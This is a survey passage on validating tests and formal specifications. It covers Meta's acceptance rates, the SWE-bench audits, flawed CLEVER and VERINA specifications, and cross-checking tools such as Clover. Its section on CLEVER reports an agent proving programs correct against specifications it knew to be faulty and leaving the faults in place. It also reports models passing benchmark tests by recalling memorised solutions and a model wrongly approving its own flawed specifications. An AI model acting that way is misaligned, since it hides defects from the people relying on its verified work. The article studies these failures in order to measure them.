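### Acceptance rates at Meta

Companies that use models to write tests often report how many of the tests their engineers accepted. The best-known figures come from *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tool that adds tests to the ones engineers have already written. The tool keeps only tests that compile, pass reliably and increase coverage. During trials on Instagram and Facebook code, engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations for production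 use.

Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report the same acceptance rate for another tool, which plants faults that could harm users' privacy and then writes tests that catch them. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of its tests but considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

These decisions had real consequences, since the tests became part of the company's code. That is an advantage over an online survey, where a careless answer costs nothing. But an acceptance rate measures how often engineers said yes, and it can be the same whether they judge well or badly. It depends on three unknown quantities:

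acceptance rate = (share of tests that are right × share of right tests accepted) + (share of tests that are wrong × share of wrong tests accepted)

The table shows three situations that would all produce a rate of 73%. The middle row uses the approval rates from Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

| Tests that are right | Right tests accepted | Wrong tests accepted | Acceptance rate | Wrong tests among those accepted |
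|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 100% | 0% | 73% | none |
| 96% | 74% | 51% | 73% | 3% |
| 60% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 40% |

In the first row, the engineers make no mistakes. In the last, they accept tests regardless of whether the tests are correct, and two in five of those they add to the code are wrong. Someone who knows only the acceptance rate cannot tell these situations apart.

A real acceptance rate is even harder to interpret, because engineers also reject tests for reasons other than correctness, such as redundancy, poor readability or the work of maintaining them. They may also accept tests that do not serve the tool's purpose, as the engineers who tried the privacy tool often did. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether engineers find a tool useful, so it can help a company decide whether to keep it.

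Filters like the one in Meta's first tool also affect the result. Discarding every failing test removes many wrong tests and suits a tool whose tests are meant to catch later changes. But when the code is buggy, this filter keeps tests that assert the bug, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, and engineers have little reason to reject them.

A company could learn more by tracking the accepted tests. When one of them fails later, an engineer has to change either the code or the test. The company could use the share of failures that lead to a corrected test to estimate roughly how many wrong tests reviewers accepted. Researchers have rechecked material in published benchmarks that people had already approved.

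### The tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures how well models fix real bugs and add features in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a report that a user or developer wrote and the project's code as it was at the time. It has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. These tests serve as the specification, but the project's developers wrote them for their own change, so they may reject other correct solutions.

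OpenAI knew that some of these tests were too restrictive. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people independently examining each one, and published the 500 it considered sound under the name SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers had to judge whether the tests fitted the written description, so their task resembled that of the participants in most of the experiments above.

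In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported what this review had missed. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, about 49 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of the original solution that the description does not mention.
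- In 18.8%, about 26 problems, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for extra functionality that the description does not request.
- In 5.1%, about 7 problems, there were other flaws.

Both narrow and wide tests are over-restrictive. In one problem with narrow tests, a drawing tool for Python code should take type annotations into account. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the project's developers happened to create for their solution. A correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another problem, with wide tests, the original change fixed three separate issues in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

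The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard. To get a minimum for the whole set, suppose that the other 362 problems have no flaws at all:

0.594 × 138 = 82 flawed problems, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%

If the later reviewers were right, at least 16% of the problems that passed the 2024 review were therefore flawed. OpenAI's summary attributes all 82 cases to tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also includes flaws in the problem descriptions. Narrow and wide tests alone account for at least 75 of the 500 problems, or 15%.

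The true share could be considerably higher, because some of the problems that o3 solved may also have over-restrictive tests. A model can pass such tests by guessing what they require or remembering it from training. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it recalled, from the project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

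The method was also much less likely to find weak tests. A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a problem easier, so the problem tends to be among those that o3 solved, which OpenAI did not audit. Even if nobody had missed an over-restrictive test, the set could still contain many tests that wrong programs pass.

The reviewers' false acceptance rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because they do not include how many of the 1,699 problems were flawed to begin with or how many of those the reviewers rejected. The reviewers might have removed hundreds of flawed problems, and so caught most of them, while letting 82 through. Still, the audit shows that three independent expert reviews per problem were not enough to keep the tests from rejecting correct work. This agrees with Pastore and colleagues' finding that adding reviewers helps little when the same material misleads most of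 them.

It helped the later reviewers that there were more of them for each problem and that a strong model had already failed on it many times. Repeated failure is a reason to suspect the test, much as ESC/Java's warnings directed Nimmer and Ernst's participants to doubtful annotations. A reviewer in 2024 who read the description, the tests and the developers' solution could easily have found them consistent and missed the flaw. The name `get_annotation` looks natural next to code that defines it, and the flaw becomes obvious only when someone imagines a different solution.

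### A replacement with similar problems

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, saying that it was not perfect but seemed to suffer less from models having seen the solutions in training. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. It estimated that roughly 30 percent of the 731 public tasks, or about 220, were flawed (NeuronFeed, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*). Some were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

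The 30% for SWE-bench Pro and the 16% for SWE-bench Verified measure different things, so they don't show that Pro's tests are twice as bad. The 30% is an estimate for a whole set and includes several kinds of flaw, of which overly strict tests are only one. The 16% is a minimum, calculated as if nearly three quarters of the problems had no flaws. The 30% is more useful for predicting what a reviewer might encounter, because OpenAI did not derive it only from tasks that models had failed.

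### Formal specifications that passed expert review

The developers who wrote the tests in SWE-bench did not expect anyone to use them to grade other solutions. The specifications in verification benchmarks are a better test of what careful experts can do, because they are written to judge other people's programs.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 specifications for problems adapted from HumanEval. The specifications are in Lean, a language in which people write programs together with proofs that a computer checks. Annotators took 25 minutes on average to write a specification and spent another 15 minutes per problem reviewing one another's work. That is about nine times as long as Kaufman and Murali's participants spent on an assertion. Thakur and colleagues state that human curation ensures the specifications are complete and robust.

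Feng and Sergey (2026) tested this claim by using random testing to examine CLEVER and VERINA, another Lean benchmark with human-curated specifications. They report the results in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on Sergey's blog "Proofs and Intuitions". Like Lahiri's method, their tool tries each specification on correct outputs and on slightly changed ones, but it evaluates the specification instead of using a verifier to find a proof. The tool flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of the 104 in CLEVER that it could process, about 10% overall. Both benchmark teams acknowledged the problems.

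Nearly all of these specifications were weak. One describes a function that finds the last position of a number in a sorted array, or returns −1 if the number isn't there. It requires that if the result is zero or more, the array holds the number at that position. Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program reads past the end of an array, so if the number to find is 0, the specification accepts position 0 in an empty array. It also accepts −2 as a result, a gap that Faria and colleagues also found in one of Claude's contracts.

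Another specification describes a function that writes a number in binary and puts "db" at both ends, so that 0 becomes "db0db". To check the digits, the specification subtracts the code of the character "0" from the code of each character. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The code of "/" is one lower than that of "0", so the specification treats "/" as the digit 0 and accepts "db/db". A reviewer who doesn't think of Lean's subtraction rule will take this for an ordinary conversion from characters to digits.

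The 10% needs two small corrections. Feng and Sergey describe all 31 cases as weak specifications, but one of the 18 in CLEVER was a fault in a reference program. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), a paper by the same group, lists another as possibly incorrect instead of weak, which leaves 16 weak specifications in CLEVER. The paper also calculates CLEVER's rate as 18 of 161, but according to the blog post the tool could test only 104, so about 15% of the CLEVER specifications tested were weak.

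### How the count grew with a closer search

Random testing can find a flaw only if the flaw affects an input in the benchmark's tests. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) searched CLEVER more thoroughly by giving each English description to an AI agent, which wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the human-written one. When the two were not equivalent, the agent had to say which was wrong and support this with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

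They concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. In another 13 cases, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and the agent and the annotators had chosen different ones. Four problems were impossible because of other parts of the benchmark. Two of these depend on unsolved questions in mathematics, such as whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers.

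The table shows what four groups of people found in the same set of specifications.

| Who examined CLEVER | How | Flawed specifications found |
|---|---|---|
| Its annotators | read one another's work, about 15 minutes each | number not published; the rest appeared as complete |
| The team behind *WybeCoder* (2026) | reviewed each specification after a model had translated it into another format | "several" |
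| Feng and Sergey | random testing of 104 specifications | 17 |
| Sosso and colleagues | agents compared each specification with their own | 80 |

The reviewers in the second row were checking a translation and may not have looked for every flaw in the original. Even so, the number of known flaws depended mainly on how people searched. The estimated error rate was about one in six after the random tests and one in two after the later search. VERINA's error rate is similarly uncertain, because the only figures come from random testing and comparisons with model-written specifications.

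Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 contained mistakes in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was meant. For example, a specification of `has_close_elements` might be meant to apply only when the threshold is not negative. If it says "the threshold is not negative and the result is True exactly when a close pair exists", it rejects every possible result for a negative threshold, so no program can satisfy it on all inputs. A reviewer who compares a specification with its description clause by clause could easily miss this mistake, because both "and" and "if … then" sound natural in an English paraphrase. In 12 other problems, Lean grouped the symbols differently from how the annotator intended. Another 21 specifications were based on a misinterpretation of the description.

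Attempting a proof was a poor way to discover these flaws. The researchers also asked the agents to write programs and prove them correct against the human-written specifications. On the 81 problems with a faulty specification or helper definition, Claude's agent reported the fault in 44 cases while attempting the proof. In 34 others, it produced a program with a valid proof and left the fault in place. It did so more often when the flaw made the specification weaker.

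Sosso and colleagues sent all their findings to the CLEVER team, who examined and accepted every one. This is useful confirmation, since the team had little reason to agree that half of its specifications were wrong. However, people were again approving judgements that a machine had helped to write, and the experiments in earlier sections give reason to be careful with a 100% approval rate. The task was easier here, because each finding came with an explanation, and a counterexample shows directly that a specification is wrong. The other two agents also reported faults in 76 and 62 of the same 81 problems, although the researchers had not used their verdicts to compile the list. The models may share some mistakes, but the three results would be unlikely to agree so closely if most of the 80 verdicts were wrong.

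Model-written specifications may now contain fewer errors than these reviewed ones. In the paper by Sergey's group, a model-based tool wrote specifications for 188 of VERINA's problems. The researchers found that 5 of these specifications (2.6%) deviated from the intended meaning, compared with 16 of the 189 human-written ones (8.5%). The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because its developers decided which side was at fault when the two differed. When the two agreed, the researchers counted both as right, so they could have missed errors that both shared.

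### Specifications of verified systems

Benchmark problems are short exercises, and an error in one harms only the measurement, but errors have also survived in the specifications of larger systems that experts built and proved correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems in which several computers cooperate to store or process data. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

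None of the bugs were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified parts to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study gives no error rate because the researchers counted bugs, not the number of conditions that the developers had written and checked. It does show that specialists who understood their systems well enough to prove them correct still approved specifications that did not match what they needed.

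Tools have since found more bugs. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) write that careful manual inspection had been the only way to find bugs in specifications. They applied their tool IronSpec, which makes specifications stricter to reveal gaps, and their other techniques to six verified systems and found ten specification bugs that inspection had missed.

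## Checking descriptions, contracts and code against each other automatically

The agents found the many errors in CLEVER's specifications by comparing each specification with a second version. Most programs already come with several accounts of what they do: an English description, a contract and the code. If two of these disagree, at least one is wrong, and a tool can find the disagreement without anyone reading the contract. It is harder to draw a conclusion when they agree.

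### The six checks in Clover

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024) built *Clover* (unrelated to CLEVER), an early version of this idea for Dafny programs. It compares each pair of texts in both directions, which makes six checks. In five of them, GPT-4 sees one text and writes its own version of another, which the tool compares with the original.

| Check | What GPT-4 writes | How the tool compares |
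|---|---|---|
| code → contract | nothing | Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the contract |
| contract → code | new code | runs the old and new code on five inputs |
| description → code | new code | runs the old and new code on five inputs |
| description → contract | a new contract | Dafny tries to prove the two contracts equivalent |
| contract → description | a new description | GPT-4 judges whether both describe the same behaviour |
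| code → description | a new description | GPT-4 judges whether both describe the same behaviour |

GPT-4 has up to three attempts to write code or a contract and receives the compiler's error messages after each failure. It writes three descriptions, only one of which has to match. The tool accepts a program only if all six checks pass.

One of their examples is a method that finds the largest number in an array. The contract requires the array to have at least one element, the result to be at least as large as every element, and the result to occur in the array. If the last condition were missing, the code would still verify, but the contract would also allow a result of 1,000 for the array [1, 2, 3]. GPT-4 would probably include the condition if it wrote a contract from the description "find the maximum element", and Dafny could then not prove the two contracts equivalent.

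Sun and colleagues hypothesise that if all six checks pass, the code is correct, the contract captures everything the code does, and both match the description. They support this with a theoretical model of reconstruction. The basic reason is that a flawed contract passes only if GPT-4, working from the description, makes the same mistake. There are many ways to get a contract wrong, so two attempts should rarely produce the same wrong one, as long as they are independent.

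The tool also requires each text to determine a single output for every input. It would not work for the method that may return any position where a value occurs, because two correct programs could return different positions and fail the comparison.

### What Clover accepted and rejected

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-style Dafny programs and made four flawed versions of each. Dafny alone would accept all the flawed versions, because the code in each still meets its contract. The table shows the share of versions that each check rejected. The researchers ran every check ten times and counted it as passed if any run succeeded.

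| Check | Correct version | Wrong description | Weak contract | Contract and description weakened together | Code and contract changed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code → contract | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| contract → code | 5% | 5% | 27% | 35% | 45% |
| description → code | 7% | 62% | 7% | 30% | 92% |
| description → contract | 12% | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| contract → description | 0% | 57% | 22% | 7% | 45% |
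| code → description | 0% | 90% | 0% | 72% | 67% |
| All six together | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full set of checks accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 flawed versions. With a single run per check, they accepted 45 of the correct programs. Most of the false rejections came from GPT-4 writing invalid Dafny, so a newer model would probably cause fewer.

The most effective check for a weak contract was to have GPT-4 write a new contract and Dafny compare the two. Asking GPT-4 to write code from the weak contract exposed only 27% of the cases. GPT-4 may have recognised a familiar function from its incomplete contract and written the usual code, which matched the original code.

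Some of the rejections happened for the wrong reason. In the fifth column, the researchers weakened the contract and the description in the same way, so the two agreed and a perfect comparison of them would have passed. But when GPT-4 wrote a contract from the description, it failed to reproduce the weakened contract half the time, and the tool counted this as an inconsistency. GPT-4 may have failed because it was familiar with the normal versions of these textbook functions. If so, that familiarity helped the tool reject the weakened versions, and it would help less with an unusual program.

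Even though none of the 60 versions of each kind was accepted, the true acceptance rate for any one kind could be as high as 5%.

In two further tests, the researchers did not plant the mistakes. In the first, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the contract from each of the 60 descriptions, with 20 attempts per program. It produced a correct answer for 41 programs. Clover accepted at least one correct answer for 39 of those, and it accepted no incorrect answers. In the second, the researchers applied Clover to 50 Dafny programs that other people had translated from Python. Clover could handle 33 of them, and it accepted 24 and rejected nine. Six of the rejected programs were flawed. In five, the description contradicted the precondition, and the sixth had a postcondition that was far too weak. The researchers judged the other three rejected programs, and all 24 accepted ones, to be correct.

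Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, replaced one of the reconstructions, in which a model writes code from the contract, with a proof. Their tool has Dafny try to prove that any value meeting the postcondition equals the method's output. For a method that returns the larger of a and b, the postcondition "the result is at least a" fails this test because it also allows results other than the maximum. The proof compares the contract only with the code, so they add a second step in which a model translates the contract back into English and the user confirms it. In their experiments, Claude 4 did the confirming, so they did not measure how well users do it. The best model they tested produced an acceptable program and contract for 76% of Clover's problems but for none of the harder problems in their own benchmark, even with four attempts at each.

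### Translating a contract back into English

When there is no precise description of the code, a tool can restate a formal statement in English and compare the restatement with a requirement. Midspiral's *claimcheck*, announced in February 2026, does this for Dafny lemmas, which are statements that Dafny proves about a program. Someone claims that a lemma covers a requirement, such as that a counter never goes below zero. One model (Claude Haiku) restates the lemma in English without seeing the requirement. A second (Claude Sonnet) then compares the restatement with the requirement and confirms or disputes the claim.

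The tool's developers tested it on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas from five small applications. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately wrong: some were true of any program, some had weakened postconditions and some covered too few cases.

| Version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two models, requirement hidden from the first | 104 of 108 (96%, three runs) |
| One model that restates and compares in a single prompt | 31 of 36 (86%) |
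| The same single prompt run through Claude Code, a coding assistant | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Confirming every claim, for comparison | 28 of 36 (78%) |

The makers credit the first version's success to hiding the requirement, because a model that has seen it may read the expected meaning into the lemma. This explanation is plausible and resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that models wrote better tests when they could not see the buggy code. But the first version also used two models, and the other versions ran only once, so the results don't isolate the cause.

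The 96% doesn't show how well the tool catches wrong lemmas, because its makers' published results don't separate wrong lemmas it accepted from false alarms. In three runs, the tool judged wrong lemmas 24 times and made four mistakes overall. If all four were of the first kind, it missed 17% of the 24, and if all four were false alarms, it missed none.

A restatement can also lose the detail that makes a specification wrong. The model's faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` requires two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold. A natural restatement is "if the function returns True, two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold", where "different" can refer to the numbers' values or their positions. A model or person comparing the restatement with the intended behavior could assume it means positions, which would be correct, and miss the assertion's error on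 [1.0, 1.0]. The restatement preserves the assertion's other flaw, which is that it omits what must hold when the function returns False, but a reader has to notice the omission. When Kaufman and Murali's participants read incomplete comments, they became more confident but not more accurate.

### Formalising a rule twice

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a method on traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law instead of code. A model translates a rule into a logical formula, then translates the formula back into English. To avoid comparing two English texts, the model also translates the new English into a second formula. A solver then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the two formulas are equivalent.

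If the formulas differ, a model examines all four texts, decides which translation went wrong and explains why. The tool then redoes that translation and every later one, up to three times. To measure whether this preserved the meaning, the researchers compared the original rule with its restatement, using a separate, much smaller model that estimates whether one text follows from another. They called the rule "drifted" if the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory.

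| Rules | Model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Drifted, if equivalent | Drifted, if not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | 9% | 14% |
| 150 traffic rules | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 14% | 35% |
| 77 wildlife rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | 24% | 45% |
| 77 wildlife rules | GPT-5.2 | 66% | 78% | 20% | 38% |

In every row, rules that failed the equivalence check drifted more often than those that passed, but the difference is modest. Across all the repair methods tested, about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 28% of those that failed. The figures for rules that failed are each based on 11 to 26 rules, and Amrollahi and colleagues note that the small model's verdicts are noisy.

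The signal is weak because the solver compares the two formulas only with each other, never with the original rule. If the second and third translations were perfect, the two formulas would always be equivalent, however badly the first translation had misrepresented the rule. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a first formula that drops one condition. The English restatement and the second formula then omit it too, and the check passes.

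A disagreement is therefore only indirect evidence of an error in the first translation. Some rules are hard to translate in either direction, so a model that fails to reproduce its formula may also have got the first formula wrong. The 26 rules that no repair method fixed fit this explanation. They included nested conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on another variable. For example, when a rule suspended a duty under some condition, the English restatement sometimes turned the exception into a positive statement, so the second formula had the opposite meaning.

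Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in the step from description to contract, because GPT-4 writes the new contract directly from the original description. An error in the original contract then shows up unless GPT-4 repeats it.

### Repairing the texts until they agree

When two texts disagree, a tool can also try to determine which one to change. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, which does this with a program, a contract and tests. ProofRover extracts logical statements from each and separates those that all three support from those in dispute. It changes the disputed statements until the program verifies, then translates the resulting contract into English for the developer to inspect.

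In one example, a model wrote a Dafny method that finds the position of the first odd number in an array. The program returns −1 if there is no odd number, but the model's contract always requires an odd number at the returned position. ProofRover changes the contract instead of the program because this requirement also conflicts with the rule against reading outside an array. The new contract applies its two conditions only when the result is a valid position.

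That makes the contract and the program agree, but a method that always returned −1 would now satisfy the contract too. The contract `true` would also end the disagreement. Tests rule out such weak contracts. If the developer supplies a test that expects a result of zero or more for the array [2, 3, 4], Dafny has to prove this from the contract alone, which it can't do if the contract allows −1 for that array. A second test, which expects −1 for [2, 2, 4], makes the tool add a condition for arrays without odd numbers.

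ProofRover can also change what a program is meant to do so that it matches a trusted test. If a test expects minus the length of the array when there are no odd numbers, ProofRover rewrites the contract to require that result and the code to return it.

Mirchev and colleagues report that their method increased the share of model-written Dafny programs that could be verified. This share measures agreement between each program and its contract, which the tool is designed to produce. Whether the final contract is what the developer wanted depends on the tests and on the developer's reading of the English account, which, like any restatement, may leave out a condition.

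### Asking a model to judge a specification

Several of these tools rely on a language model's judgement at some point, and the evidence suggests that these judgements miss omissions. Sun and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge leaned towards accepting two descriptions as long as they did not contradict each other, and often overlooked information that only one of them contained. In Clover's results table, going from contract to description exposed only 22% of the weak contracts, although a contract is weak because it omits something.

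A model's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. When GPT-5.2 was asked which translation of a Texas rule was wrong, it chose the first in 83% of the traffic cases and 97% of the wildlife cases. The prompt told it to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. After the researchers removed this instruction and asked again about the rules that had failed, the rate at which it chose the first translation fell from 85% to 9% for traffic rules and from 96% to 16% for wildlife rules.

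*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between a model's judgement and a mechanical test. The researchers had six models write preconditions and postconditions for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. To run these specifications on concrete cases, they extended a Verus feature that turns specifications into executable code. For each test, their tool first uses the verifier to check whether the specification accepts the case, and runs the specification if the verifier can't decide.

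The tests are unusually demanding. Besides Codeforces' official tests, they include "hacks", which are inputs that competitors submitted to break someone else's solution after it had passed the official tests. A hack that breaks a solution supplies a wrong output that was plausible enough to come from a real program. If Codeforces rejects a hack as an invalid input, it becomes a test of the precondition. The average problem has four kinds of test:

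| Test | What a right specification does | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accepts it | 80 |
| Invalid input | rejects it | 21 |
| Right output | accepts it | 78 |
| Wrong output | rejects it | 55 |

A specification had to pass every test to count as a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 78% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51%. The three open models succeeded on 22% to 26%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% without the tests that a specification should reject, so many of its specifications accepted everything they should but were too weak to reject the rest.

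Some specifications were too permissive, allowing inputs that the problem rules out or accepting suboptimal outputs when the problem asked for the best one. Others were too strict. In one case, Gemini's overly complicated condition on intervals rejected correct answers, while Claude found a simpler condition that worked.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. Of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test, it marked 49 (26%) as correct. Those 49 judgments were certainly wrong, because each specification had mishandled a concrete test case.

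The judge still removed most of the flawed specifications. About 336 of the model's specifications passed every test, so roughly 36% of those that compiled were flawed. If the judge approved all 336, about 13% of the specifications it approved would be flawed, and if it rejected some of them, the share would be higher. Some of the 336 may also be wrong in ways the finite set of tests did not catch, and this comparison would not count those errors.

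Testing a specification by running it requires cases with known answers. Codeforces has collected these from thousands of competitors, but a programmer who asks for a new function has only a few examples or none. A model judge doesn't require them, so people will probably use one when they don't have enough cases to run the test.

### Mistakes that all the texts share

Comparing texts with each other cannot reveal that they all consistently describe a program the user did not ask for. Sun and colleagues list the cases in which one, two or all three of their texts change, but set aside the case in which all three do. One of their reasons is that three texts that change consistently are a correct account of a different program.

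The function that removes duplicates shows how this could happen. Suppose the programmer wants repeated numbers removed entirely, but a model interprets the description as asking for one copy of each number and writes the code and contract accordingly. When the tool prompts the same model to write a new contract from the description, the model will probably interpret it the same way again. The proof succeeds, the outputs match, and the restatement "each value appears once" sounds like what the programmer wrote, so all six checks could pass.

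The comparison catches more errors when the errors in the three texts are independent. Suppose each text is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong in one case out of 1,000, and the comparison misses that case only if they are wrong in the same way. If every error comes from a misreading that affects all three texts, they are wrong together in 100 cases out of 1,000, and the comparison catches none of them.

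Real errors fall somewhere in between, and the Codeforces problems give some indication of where. Agarwal and colleagues looked at wrong specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written for problems with a single right output for each input. For 187 of these problems, they also had the model's attempt at an ordinary program, and 153 of the programs (82%) were correct. So in most cases the model understood the problem well enough to program it but made a mistake in the specification. Comparing the specification with the code could expose such a mistake. If the specification is too strict, the proof fails, and if it is too weak, a check like that of Zeng and colleagues can show that it allows results the code never gives.

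However, contest problems are well suited to this kind of comparison. Their descriptions are precise because thousands of people compete to solve them, so most errors are probably slips in a difficult notation rather than misreadings of the request. An everyday request to a coding assistant is much shorter and leaves more unspecified. Misreadings are likely to be more common there, and they carry over from one text to the next.

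Two texts are not independent at all if a tool derives one from the other. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) tested a method at Meta that recovers an English specification from finished code and the conversation in which a developer and an AI assistant produced it. A second agent then rebuilds the code from the specification alone. The researchers scored the rebuilt code from 0 to 6, basing half the score on tests from the original session and half on models' judgements of the code's behaviour. Across 72 real projects, the rebuilt code averaged 5.06, and 5.74 after the researchers refined the specifications. In one example, the specification scored 6, while the developer's own summary of the same change scored 0.5 because it left out rules such as when to skip a record.

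These scores show that the specifications are detailed enough to reproduce the software, but not that the software is right, because the method treats whatever the developer accepted during the session as a requirement. If the developer overlooked a bug, the specification can describe it and the second agent can rebuild it. Paltenghi and Chandra suggest that people should review such specifications instead of code, and leave studying how well that would work to future research.

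Comparing the texts can expose a shared misreading only if one of them contains something that did not come from the model. For the function that removes duplicates, one test from the programmer expecting [1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] would be enough, because that output contradicts both the code and the contract.

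## How to design an experiment that measures validation accuracy

Nobody knows how often programmers would approve a vacuous specification of something they want themselves, because none of the experiments described so far measured it. An experiment to measure it would also have to avoid design problems that make many existing accuracy figures hard to interpret.

### Establishing which specifications are flawed

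As in the Korean studies of invariants, a counterexample proves that the label "flawed" is correct, but the label "good" means only that nobody has found a flaw yet. Half of the reviewed specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably wrong.

Wrong labels distort the results. Suppose participants reject 80% of flawed specifications and 20% of good ones, but one in ten of the specifications labelled good has a flaw the experimenter missed. The measured false rejection rate is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% instead of 20%, and the participants who find the hidden flaws lose the most points.

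A verifier can't always establish whether a specification is correct. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared model-written specifications with human-written ones by trying to prove them equivalent. In three cases the prover could prove only one direction, and the researchers found by hand that the specifications were equivalent. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a successful proof can also mislead if the code is wrong.

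It is safer to start from a specification that several people and tools have tried to break, plant a flaw in a copy, and store a counterexample with the flawed copy. If a participant gives a reason for rejecting a specification labeled "good", the experimenter should recheck it. Prasad and colleagues asked participants to explain every answer that differed from the expected one, and used some of these comments to revise the problems during pilot rounds.

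Some experiments have no human participants. The tool in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) shows the programmer a case where two candidate formulas give different results, but in the experiments a program that knew the right answer replaced the programmer. That design can show whether the tool's questions are useful, but not how often people answer them wrongly.

### Which flaws, and which question

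An experiment measures accuracy only on the kinds of flaws it includes. The 49% that Kaufman and Murali measured, for example, applies only to over-restrictive assertions. A better design includes every kind of flaw and reports each rate separately. If people rejected 80% of over-restrictive specifications and 20% of weak ones, the average of 50% would not show how well they detected either kind.

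Vacuous specifications need particular care, because some are obvious and others are not. Anyone can see that `assert True` checks nothing. This assertion for `has_close_elements` is harder to judge:

```
assert threshold >= 0 or not result
```

The assertion requires the function to return False if the threshold is negative. If the precondition already excludes negative thresholds, the assertion can never fail, even though it is true of a correct program and looks like careful handling of an unusual case.

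To find out whether participants notice that an assertion is empty, the experimenter has to ask whether every program that satisfies the specification would do what the participant wants. Asking "Is this correct?" would not reveal this, because an empty assertion never rejects a right answer.

Participants also need something to compare the specification with, such as code, a written description, or their own intent. If the code has a bug or the description is ambiguous, the experimenter may mark a reasonable answer wrong. If participants use their own intent, the experimenter has to find out what it is, preferably before they see a specification that might change it.

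Whether participants may run code matters, because people with a checker did well on invariants that others misjudged on paper. The experiment measures unaided reading if running code is forbidden, and the combined performance of person and tool if it is allowed. Both are useful to know, so the best design randomly assigns participants to one of the two conditions and records every input they try.

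Online participants may also use a tool the experimenter didn't provide. Prasad and colleagues noticed unusually short completion times in a test round and suspected people were copying the policies elsewhere, so they replaced the policy text with images. Current language models can read images, so a supervised session would be a stronger safeguard.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Overall accuracy depends on both how well people tell flawed specifications from good ones and how readily they approve specifications. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that reading a specification leaves a person with some suspicion. Flawed specifications cause more suspicion on average, but some flawed ones look fine and some good ones look odd. The person rejects a specification when their suspicion passes a threshold.

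*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With "flawed" as the signal, the formulas are:

d′ = z(share of flawed rejected) − z(share of good rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of flawed rejected) + z(share of good rejected)]

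The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, participants rejected 49.0% of the flawed assertions and 26.1% of the good ones:

- z(49.0%) = −0.025
- z(26.1%) = −0.640
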